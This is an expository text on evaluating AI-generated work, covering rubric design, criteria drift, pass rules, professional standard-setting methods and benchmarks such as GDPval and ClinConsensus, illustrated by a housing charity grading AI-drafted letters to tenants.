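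Good answers can also take different approaches, each with its own requirements. *ReasModel* (2026), which covers reports on mathematical modelling problems, applies the criteria for a method only when a report uses it, so a report loses no marks for using a different method. The charity can write conditional criteria too. A draft need not suggest negotiating with the landlord, but if it does, it must also warn the tenant that talks will not extend her deadline for challenging the increase.

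*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) offers a test for unnecessary criteria. In its example, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. Editing a two-step answer to break the criterion removes the answer's whole justification and makes it worse, so the criterion looks necessary. But another answer may justify 29 in a single step, and splitting that step in two improves nothing, so the criterion should be dropped. A rubric writer needs to try each criterion on an acceptable answer built in a different way.

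*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) suggests that experts quite often write overly narrow criteria. The paper re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote criteria for analysing moral dilemmas. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. An AI model judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria broke this rule and proposed more general versions, which a second model reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, though their answers hadn't changed. This shows how much the wording of criteria affects scores. But looser criteria would raise scores even if there had been nothing wrong with the old ones, and no philosopher decided which were too narrow.

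### How grading changes the criteria

Even people who write criteria carefully can't foresee everything a system will produce. They need criteria to grade outputs, but they change those criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*

They observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and the user edits them. The user then marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine people who had built language-model systems each used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In their task, a model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets, without treating hashtags as names.

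Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of the latter had required every name the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. The instructions did not settle whether an output could list "Nike" without the symbol when the tweet contained "#Nike". One participant said no and another said yes. A third admitted to twice failing outputs just to be consistent with earlier marks.

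The Nike question existed from the start, and an example revealed it. The change from "every" to "most" is more worrying. Perhaps the first version was too strict, or the participants lowered their standard to what the model could manage. One way to tell is to ask whether you could justify the change by what users need, without mentioning the system's outputs.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, and compare them to legal standards, which judges keep refining as new cases arrive. Their evidence is thin, since nine people each spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. Caseworkers who have corrected letters for years probably have steadier standards, though they may not know the typical faults of AI drafts. Later toolmakers have still adopted the idea. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that make users state all their criteria at the start, and *RubricCraft*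 (2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by comparing it with differing attempts.

For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote rubrics without seeing any of the answers, so that no criterion would favour a particular answer.

### Revising first and freezing afterwards

Criteria written without reading any outputs will miss faults. But if the criteria keep changing while the pass rate is being measured, early and late outputs have to meet different standards, and the pass rate is hard to interpret. The solution is to revise the criteria on one batch of outputs, then keep them fixed while measuring the pass rate on another.

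The charity begins with criteria based on what tenants and caseworkers need. Caseworkers then grade a first batch of drafts and describe in their own words what is wrong with each bad one. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everybody should have to look at 20 outputs first. The caseworkers then sort their notes into named faults, such as "assumed a date" or "buried the urgent step". Huang and colleagues similarly read 100 cases to find out why agents lost points, grouped them into failure types and wrote rules for borderline cases.

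The criteria must catch every important fault without rejecting drafts that caseworkers would be happy to send. Tkachenko and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric by having a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric may overlook. A second model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists the defects, and any the rubric does not cover become new criteria. The charity could do this by hand by asking a caseworker to write a letter that meets every criterion but she would be ashamed to send.

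After revising the criteria, the caseworkers regrade the first batch to see whether the new wording works. Then they freeze the rubric and give it a version number. Fixed criteria also help graders agree. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, the correlation between different judge models' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a frozen checklist for each question replaced scores on a few abstract qualities. The increase can't be credited entirely to freezing, because the checklists were also more concrete than what they replaced, and the comparison did not involve human graders.

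The charity then measures the pass rate on fresh drafts. It can't use the first batch, because caseworkers shaped the criteria around those drafts and developers may since have corrected the faults found in them. If a new fault turns up, graders record it but finish the batch with the frozen version of the criteria. They can add a criterion afterwards, but they have to regrade the batch with the new version. Caseworkers who are sending letters should hear about a dangerous fault at once.

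### Narrow checks or an overall judgement

Grading each letter against narrow criteria takes much more work than deciding whether it is good, but there are practical reasons, among others, to do it. When two graders disagree about a narrow criterion, they can see what they disagree about, and a developer who learns that a draft contains an assumed date knows what to fix.

Narrow criteria also make scores more consistent. Huang and colleagues had a judge model score 50 fixed outputs five times each. When the model gave one overall mark, the standard deviation of an output's scores was 4.5 percentage points. A rubric reduced this to 2.6, and adding the direct tests and source checks reduced it to 1.4. In *From Relevance to Utility*, a rubric also raised the model's agreement with people, from 68.7% when it judged usefulness directly to 79.3%.

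A rubric does not make a grader look things up, though. Huang and colleagues planted 472 faults in agents' work. The judge giving an overall mark caught 81% of them, the one using only the rubric caught 83%, and the full method caught 91%. When the fault was a single altered value, such as a price, the judge using only the rubric caught fewer than the one giving an overall mark (68% against 74%). The full method also wrongly flagged 12% of the unaltered items.

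Judging an answer as a whole can make sense because its quality can depend on how its parts fit together. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, suggests that weighing, judgement and persuasiveness in legal writing may be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues concede that their own yes-or-no checks lose nuance, especially in creative writing. A letter to a tenant could likewise pass a dozen checks and still sound cold and impersonal.

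The charity would probably do best to use narrow criteria wherever a grader could point to the sentence that breaks them, and leave clarity and tone to judgement. In the first batch, it can ask whether the caseworker would send each draft after light editing. If she would not send a draft that meets every criterion, either the rubric has a gap or she is applying a personal preference, and it is worth finding out which before the rubric is final.

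Tkachenko and colleagues advise using as few criteria as possible and making each one clear, understandable on its own and limited to one requirement. They also advise leaving out criteria that every existing model would meet. This suits a benchmark, which is meant to distinguish between models. But the charity wants to know whether drafts are fit to use, so a criterion that every draft meets is still worth keeping if breaking it would harm a tenant.

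### Model-written rubrics

A language model can suggest criteria in seconds. Eight of the nine people who tried EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by the criteria it suggested, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. The participants usually deleted some criteria and added one or two of their own. Researchers disagree about how good model-written criteria are without this editing.

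Zhang and colleagues tested judge models on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They chose hard pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident. Guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. The best judges picked it about 58% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and about 85% of the time with rubrics written by people.

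In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric misses this and rewards correct arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks. A similar rubric for the charity would favour drafts that guess the date on a tenant's notice.

Other studies have also found model-written rubrics weak. *RubricRAG* (2026) found them generic and under-specified unless the model had seen rubrics for similar questions. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely answer rankings from six automatic methods' rubrics matched those from expert rubrics. The best method, their own, reached an average correlation of only 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and they advise having experts review every generated rubric. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional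 Transfer* found that newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, still wrote rubrics of middling quality, with few clear differences between models.

Human-written rubrics aren't always better than model-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that automatically builds rubrics from the combined contents of several reports. These rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, against 40% for ordinary model-written rubrics and 28% for human ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which covers financial research, notes that the experts' rubrics in one benchmark list many facts that the questions don't ask for. Zhu and Lazar found that rubrics by three leading models included 84 to 89% of what was in the philosophers' rubrics.

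The disagreement is partly about which standard to use. Tkachenko and colleagues treat expert rubrics as the standard, while Zhu and Lazar argue that the experts' criteria were faulty. Including most of an expert's points is also easier than knowing which ones are essential. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 13.7% of the models' criteria were rigid but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of people's. The charity can therefore use a model to propose criteria, and several different good letters as examples of the alternatives, but caseworkers should decide what a draft must do.

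### The charity's rubric

Suppose that, after revising its criteria on a first batch, the charity settles on six lines.

| | An acceptable draft... |
|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | gives only sums, dates and legal rules that agree with the tenant's message and the charity's current guidance |
| 2. Answer | answers everything the tenant asked |
| 3. Missing facts | asks for any missing fact that could change the advice, or flags it to the caseworker |
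| 4. Urgent step | puts the step that cannot wait before any other advice |
| 5. Further help | names a relevant page of the current guidance and offers a free appointment |
| 6. Clarity and tone | fits on one side of paper, is clear to a worried reader, and neither frightens her nor promises too much |

The last two lines each cover several things, which Tkachenko and colleagues advise against. The charity accepts this to keep the form short, and asks graders to note which part a draft failed.

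The tenant from the earlier example wants to know how much more she would pay over a year if her rent rose from £800 to £860 a month, and what she can do about it. Suppose the charity's guidance is that she can challenge the increase at a tribunal but must apply before the new rent starts. She hasn't said when that is.

The first draft is a list of five short points. The first point is that she should find the start date on the landlord's notice today, because she must apply to the tribunal before that date. The others are a request to reply with the date, the yearly total of the increase (£720), a link to the guidance on tribunals and the offer of a free telephone appointment.

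The second draft is a warmer letter in four paragraphs. It also starts with the date and asks her to send a photograph of the notice. But it suggests she first try to negotiate a smaller increase with her landlord, and warns that this will not give her longer to apply. It gives the same £720, links to a page about negotiating a rent increase and offers her a free appointment at the charity's office.

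The third draft is the most polished. It includes a brief expression of sympathy, explains the tribunal in two clear sentences and gives her deadline for applying as 28 days from today. Its £720 figure is correct, and it links to the right page and offers a free appointment.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
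| 3. Missing facts | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Urgent step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Further help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Clarity and tone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two drafts differ in advice and form, but both meet all six criteria. The third meets only four, though a grader going by overall impression might well prefer it. But the guidance contains no 28-day rule, so a tenant who trusts the letter could lose her chance to challenge the new rent if it starts in ten days.

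## Deciding when one output passes

The charity's third draft met four of the six criteria. The pass rule determines whether that is enough, by turning an output's results on all the criteria into a pass or a fail. The charity needs this verdict as well as a score because a caseworker either tidies up a draft and sends it or puts it aside and writes the reply herself. If every criterion counted equally and the pass mark were 60%, the third draft would pass with 67% despite its invented deadline.

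### Averages, full marks and vetoes

A weighted average lets strengths offset faults, which examiners call compensatory scoring. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie) gives the example of a student who scores 20 in geometry, where the pass mark is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. The total of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks, so the student passes under compensatory scoring but fails under conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in each subject.

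Zieky and Perie think that in many school subjects it makes sense to let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, since people are not equally good at everything. This makes no sense in a test of English for learners, where reading well does not make up for being unable to speak. A letter to a tenant is more like the language test, because a kind tone does not make up for a wrong date.

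But small failure rates multiply when an output has to meet every criterion. Suppose a system meets each of ten criteria in 95% of its outputs, and the misses are independent of one another. The share of outputs that meet all ten is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The share of outputs that pass falls to 36% with 20 criteria and to 21% with 30. A team can therefore halve its pass rate just by writing a longer rubric.

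Grading mistakes multiply in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an output meets, 18% of flawless outputs will fail a ten-criterion rubric. Zieky and Perie likewise note that when a student has to pass every part of an exam separately, the least reliable score controls the result.

An evaluator can also combine the two approaches. One way is to average the component scores but fail an output that falls below a minimum on any component. Another is to fail any output with a serious fault, such as an invented deadline, whatever its total score.

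However, a check should have a veto only if it is reliable. In EverydayBench, the benchmark of everyday jobs, Huang and colleagues give the judge model the findings of the direct tests and source checks, but no finding automatically fails an output. A source check may fail only because a cited page didn't load, which may matter little to the work as a whole.

### Nearly everything, half the time

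The gap between the average and the strict rule can be very large. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. One question asks whether a hospital's chief medical officer should promote a brilliant clinician who doesn't fit the hospital's collaborative culture. An automated process turns each instructor's written solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria, and a judge model marks the answers against it.

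| Model | Average share of criteria met | Questions with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The strict rule also separates the models more. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is 6.8 percentage points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average and 17.6 points behind on complete answers. The two Claude models swap ranks, although the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

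The 615 questions have 8,369 criteria, or about 13.6 each. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had missed criteria independently, it would have met every criterion on only about 19% of questions. It did so on 49.6% because its misses were concentrated in the remaining answers, which missed 23% of their criteria on average. Assuming independence shows why long rubrics are hard to pass in full, but it underestimates how many outputs will pass, since an output that goes wrong in one respect often goes wrong in others.

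Patel and colleagues call the 49.6% from complete-answer scoring a conservative lower bound on the share of good answers, because an answer fails if it misses one criterion, even if many instructors might consider it analytically sufficient. They argue that it may be unreasonable to expect an answer to a subjective question to include everything in the instructor's solution. This is fair, since another capable instructor might have left out some of those points.

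The strict figure may still be too high. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, the judge model checks only for the points on the checklist. An answer can therefore meet every criterion and also contain a false claim without being penalized for it.

The 88.4% figure is the average share of criteria met, not the share of good answers. A system could reach it with answers that are all slightly incomplete or with a mix of perfect and very bad ones. To find out how many answers are good enough, someone has to choose a pass mark.

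### How examiners choose a pass mark

Examiners in the professions have the same problem, since they must decide how far below full marks a new nurse or pilot can score and still pass. They have developed dozens of methods for choosing the pass mark, and three are especially common.

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, sets a test's pass mark from judgments about its questions. A panel of judges first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning one who is only just good enough. Each judge then estimates, for every question, how many of 100 such candidates would get it right. The judges usually discuss their estimates and may revise them. The average of the final estimates is the pass mark.

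*An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example in which 13 judges rate ten questions in two rounds. In the first round, the most lenient judge's estimates average 57% and the strictest judge's average 82%. In the second round, the range narrows to 63% to 79%. The overall average is then 73.8%, so a candidate must answer 8 of the 10 questions correctly to pass.

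The method's weakness is that the borderline candidate is imaginary. Cizek cites a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education that called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a clear idea of such a person or keep it in mind. Zieky and Perie accept the method but want a "reality check" against real candidates' scores.

The borderline-group method starts with real candidates. Judges who know the candidates' work, or have watched them perform, pick out those whose skills are neither quite adequate nor really inadequate. The examiners look up these candidates' test scores and take the median as the pass mark. They use the median because it is barely affected by extreme scores, which probably come from candidates who didn't belong in the group. There may be few borderline candidates, though, and judges tend to include candidates they found hard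 to judge.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort the candidates into competent and not competent, preferably without knowing their scores. Examiners then calculate the share of candidates judged competent at each score, and set the pass mark at the score where this share reaches 50%. Some examiners instead draw a curve of the scores for each group and set the mark where the curves cross. Examiners can also raise the mark if wrongly passing somebody would do more harm than wrongly failing them, or lower it if wrongly failing them would do more harm.

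The charity could use any of these methods on letters. For the Angoff method, caseworkers would estimate how many barely acceptable letters out of 100 would meet each criterion. For the others, they would read real drafts and decide which were borderline, or which they would send, before anyone added up the scores.

### Judgement in the open

These methods can give very different answers. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) applied them to a 48-item checklist for physiotherapy students helping patients move in bed. They also tried the Patient Safety method, which sets a separate pass mark for essential items. All nine judges had to agree that an item was essential to a patient's safety, and they chose 14. Tappan and colleagues then worked out how many of 92 earlier students would have passed under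 each method.

| Method | Pass mark | Earlier students who would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 60.9% |
| Patient Safety | 85.0% on essential items, 66.1% on the others | 96.7% |

Almost every student would pass under the Angoff method, while nearly four in ten would fail under the borderline-group method. The judges differed between methods, which may explain some of the gap, but *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports that most studies find different pass marks with different methods. It also cites the measurement specialist Brennan's view that there is little reason to expect the methods to agree.

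In 1978, the education researcher Gene Glass made the best-known objection to setting pass marks at all. He argued that they are arbitrary or rest on arbitrary premises, and called the process "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined".

Most defenders of pass marks admit that the marks rest on judgement. Zieky and Perie say that "No purely objective methods exist" and that even a perfect panel would have no true pass mark to discover. But the judgement need not be capricious. Cizek compares setting a pass mark to due process in law. The judges follow rational rules set in advance, apply them consistently and describe them openly. Zieky and Perie advise examiners to record who the judges were, how they were trained, what they decided at each stage and why anyone adjusted the result. The record should be good enough for someone to reconstruct and defend the decision after the participants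 have forgotten the details.

Publishing how a pass mark was set doesn't prove that the mark is right, but it does let other people find mistakes. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* (Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues, 2025) uses the three common methods to set a pass mark for a procedure that delivers a lung drug to premature babies. It reports marks of 70.6% from the Angoff method, 66% from contrasting groups and 63.4% from the borderline group. The last mark is based on a reported average of 31.70 points out of 50. Readers can check that average only because the paper includes a table, which gives the 13 borderline performances an average of 29.42, or 58.8%. The figure of 31.70 matches the average of all 32 performances that the two judges classified alike, including the clear passes and clear failures. The paper recommends the Angoff mark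 on the grounds that a higher mark is safer for patients, and the slip doesn't affect that recommendation.

The physiotherapy study also supports treating dangerous faults separately. Tappan and colleagues found that students' scores on the 14 safety items predicted whether an examiner would pass them overall, and that their total scores did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because only 12 of the 85 students in that analysis failed. Still, the result suggests that the examiners were already applying something like a veto, which a single pass mark on the total would have hidden.

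### A threshold from physicians' answers

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its pass mark for AI answers on physicians' own performance. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians. Physicians answered 285 of the cases themselves, and a separate group of physicians graded those answers against the same criteria. The answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average, so Zheng and colleagues set the pass mark at 10.

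Their measure, the Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score, gives an answer no credit below the threshold and increasing credit above it. If an answer meets *s* of *N* criteria and the threshold is *k*, then

credit = max(0, *s* − *k* + 1) ÷ (*N* − *k* + 1)

With 30 criteria and a threshold of 10, an answer that meets *s* criteria gets a credit of (*s* − 9) ÷ 21 if *s* is at least 10, and nothing otherwise. An answer that meets 10 criteria gets 4.8%, one that meets 15 gets 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 gets 100%. A model's score is its average credit over all the cases.

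Suppose two models each answer two cases. The steady model meets 12 criteria both times, and the erratic one meets 6 and then 18.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 40% | 40% |
| Answers that reach the threshold | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage score | 14.3% | 21.4% |

The erratic model gets the higher coverage score, although half its answers fall below the threshold of 10, because all answers below 10 count the same, while those above it count for more the higher they are. The share of answers that reach the threshold is a better measure for anyone who mainly wants to avoid inadequate answers.

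The formula also accounts for much of the paper's main result. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria but had a coverage score of only 32.9%. A model that met exactly 52.1% of the criteria in every answer would always clear the threshold easily, yet it would score 31.6%. The gap alone therefore doesn't show how many answers fell short, though Zheng and colleagues read such gaps as a sign that many answers pick up scattered points without reaching the threshold. Their count of near misses is better evidence. Models met 8 or 9 criteria in 2,608 of 27,500 answers, or 9.5%.

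More oddly, the physicians themselves met only a third of the criteria on average, and their median was 9, so at least half of their answers would have earned no credit. One explanation is that the criteria describe everything a very thorough answer might contain, while a physician answering a question will usually leave out much that is true and relevant. The general list that guided the rubric writers runs from emergency warnings to advice on medical insurance. Zheng and colleagues had also removed cases on which AI models met more than half the criteria, which probably left cases that are hard for anyone to cover fully. Or perhaps the physicians, many of them still in training, wrote hurried and incomplete answers.

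The data can't show whether 10 out of 30 is a reasonable minimum standard, because nobody reports having asked whether each physician's answer was good enough. Zheng and colleagues say their approach follows the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods, but both depend on that judgement. Without it, 10 out of 30 only describes what these physicians typically wrote. It would be a minimum standard only if half of their answers were unacceptable.

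Zheng and colleagues warn that 10 is "not a universal clinical safety threshold" and that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is fit for clinical use. The criteria all count equally, so an answer that met 29 of them but failed to send a patient with a heart attack to hospital would score 95.2%. The researchers leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

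The threshold is more useful for comparing models. Zheng and colleagues recalculated the scores with several thresholds between 6 and 16. The ranking hardly changed, and the same three models came top each time.

### What moving the pass mark does

In EverydayBench, a judge model scores each component of an output from 1 to 5. The output passes if its weighted average is at least 4.25 (85% of the maximum) and no component scores below 3. An output that is good throughout, scoring 4 on every component, therefore fails.

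Huang and colleagues tested how much their results depend on this choice. They recalculated the pass rates for 1,463 outputs from 19 systems using different cutoffs, keeping the floor at 3. The last column of the table shows how closely each cutoff's ranking of the systems matches the ranking at 85%, where 1 means the two are identical.

| Cutoff | All outputs that pass | Claude Opus 5.5 outputs that pass | Match with the ranking at 85% |
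|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 0.87 |

Wherever the cutoff lies, the best system is either Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. Somebody choosing between systems could therefore pick almost any cutoff up to 90% and reach much the same conclusion. But somebody who wants to know whether Claude Opus 5.5 is good enough would get an answer of 86% or 12%, depending on the cutoff, from exactly the same outputs. The charity is in this second position, since it has to find out whether 85% of its drafts are usable. (EverydayBench's 85% is a mark for a single output, so it has nothing to do with the charity's figure.)

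The floor made little difference. Without it, five more outputs would have passed, and the pass rate would have risen from 31.7% to 32.1%. Raising the floor to 4 lowered the rate to 28.8%. The effect was small mostly because a high cutoff already rules out most outputs with a bad component. If an output has four equally weighted components and one scores 2, the other three must all score 5 for the average to reach 85%. The floor would matter more with a lower cutoff, or with so many components that one bad score barely moved the average.

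The floor is worth keeping because it has almost no downside and catches the rare output that is excellent apart from one serious failure. But it doesn't replace a veto for dangerous faults. A component can cover several requirements, so an output that breaks the most important one might still score 3 for partly fulfilling the component.

### The charity's pass rule

The charity bases its rule on what a caseworker can do in the three minutes allowed for checking and lightly editing a draft. She has time to add a missing link, offer an appointment or cut a few sentences, but not to research a question the draft ignored or work out which missing fact would change the advice. If the urgent step is missing or in the wrong place, she has to rethink the letter.

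A draft passes if it meets all of the first four criteria (accuracy, answer, missing facts and urgent step) and at least one of the last two (further help, and clarity and tone). A draft that misses both of the last two fails, because correcting both would usually take more than light editing. A warm tone can't make up for a wrong date, because the charity doesn't score drafts with points.

The rule is demanding, although it allows one miss. If a system met each criterion independently in 95% of drafts, about 81% of drafts would pass. To reach the 85% the charity needs, it would have to meet each criterion about 96% of the time, or just over 97% if a draft had to meet all six. Faults will probably cluster in the same drafts, as they did in BusinessCaseBench, in which case a system could reach 85% while meeting each criterion somewhat less often.

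Before using the rule, the charity tests it on the first batch of drafts. Caseworkers have already said which of these they would send after light editing, so the test borrows from the contrasting-groups method. If the rule fails many drafts that caseworkers would send, or passes many that they would not, the charity finds out why and revises it. It then freezes the rule and the rubric, because it could otherwise easily relax the rule just enough to reach 85%. When the charity reports the pass rate, it also reports the percentage of drafts that meet all six criteria, so that readers can see how much the allowance raises the pass rate.

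Graders record separately whether a draft contains a serious error. Every draft with a serious error fails, but many failed drafts don't contain one. A letter that ignores the tenant's second question fails because it wastes the caseworker's time, and it counts only against the 85% pass target. The third draft, with its invented 28 days, counts against both that target and the 1% limit on serious errors.

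## Using human work as the standard

Evaluators can base part of their decision about how good an output must be on work that people already do and accept. They can ask whether the output is at least as good as what a competent person would deliver, or whether the person who normally receives such work would accept it. The charity would ask whether its drafts are as good as caseworkers' own replies, or whether a caseworker would send them. Neither question requires a reference answer, so two very different letters can both pass.

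### Blind comparison with an expert

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares AI models with professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the work the professional produced in response. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded guide to making reservations. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete a task.

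For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained the ranking. Each comparison counted as a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Every model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

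Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how closely graders agreed. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the gap between two graders' scores from 1. Pairs of experts averaged 71% agreement, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 averaged 66% agreement with the experts. Two graders who chose winners by tossing coins would average 50%, so the experts scored 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16. The automated grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own answers higher.

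In the original GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. In a later conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues (2026), the top model won or tied roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but these figures are comparable with the 74% only if experts graded them too. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

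The poster treats 50% as the point where models match experts. That threshold is slightly too low when ties count in the model's favour. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and graders call 10% of comparisons a tie. Each side wins 45%, so the model wins or ties 55%. Epoch AI shows wins alone by default, which makes a 50% threshold too high, since an equally good model would score only 45%. If each tie counts as half a win, an equally good model scores exactly 50%.

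### How bad are the losses?

The graders' written reasons show that models most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions. In the later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often left out the promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed instructions better. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

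Some faults were easy to fix. Black squares appeared in over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated. When the researchers wrote a longer prompt that told the model to check its layouts, the squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

A win rate counts a clumsy layout and a dangerous diagnosis equally, as one loss each. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked more experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. About 26% were for work that was unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work. The rest, nearly half, were for usable work that was weaker than the professional's.

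Going by these ratings, a model that usually loses to an expert may still produce usable work about four times in five. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, they made up about 18% of all its work. The usable share could be lower, because work can be unfit for use and still beat a worse human attempt. But the catastrophic losses came to nearly 2% of all its work, which would break a limit like the charity's 1% on serious errors. A higher win rate alone would not show that this problem had gone. Nobody rated the professionals' work on the same scale, so it isn't clear how often they made such mistakes.

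Estimates of time saved also depend on whether work that loses to a human's is treated as unusable. On average, the professionals took 404 minutes per task, and the graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert would redo everything that did not win, for an average of about 360 minutes per task with GPT-5. If the expert redid only the 18% that was unfit for use, the average would be about 185 minutes. The second figure excludes time spent improving weak but usable work, and neither figure includes the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

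### Rankings without people

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has a similar name and uses the GDPval tasks, but it answers another question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares models' work with that of other models and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Only the gap between two ratings matters. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another has an expected share of wins, with ties as half, of

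1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. In November 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was rated 1866, so it would be expected to win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Muse Wonder Full was second at 1857, and Claude Opus 5.5 would be expected to win 51% of comparisons with it. Each rating is uncertain by about 25 points either way.

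Someone choosing between models can use this ranking, but even the top model may not be good enough. The ratings are only relative, so adding 100 points to all of them would leave every prediction the same. One remedy is to include professionals' work in the comparisons as if it came from another model, which would give the professionals a rating too. Another is to ask the graders after each comparison whether they would accept either piece of work.

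### Would the recipient accept it?

In software, the recipient of a change is often a project's maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the project. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to make this decision for 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They reviewed the changes as they normally would, except that they had no automated checks to run and ignored missing tests. They rejected some changes because they were badly written or broke the project's conventions, and others because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

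METR also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). Without this check, a reader might have blamed every rejection on the AI systems. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

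The adjustment is sensible but rough. With only 47 human changes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%, even if the model's 34% were exact. METR's published error ranges don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers' time is expensive, so the coding company Cognition has them set the standard in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks come from open-source developers, who each spent more than 40 hours per task on projects they maintain. For each task, the developer writes criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Tests and scripts check what they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

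One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program works correctly, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer had decided that this problem should block a change, so the change failed.

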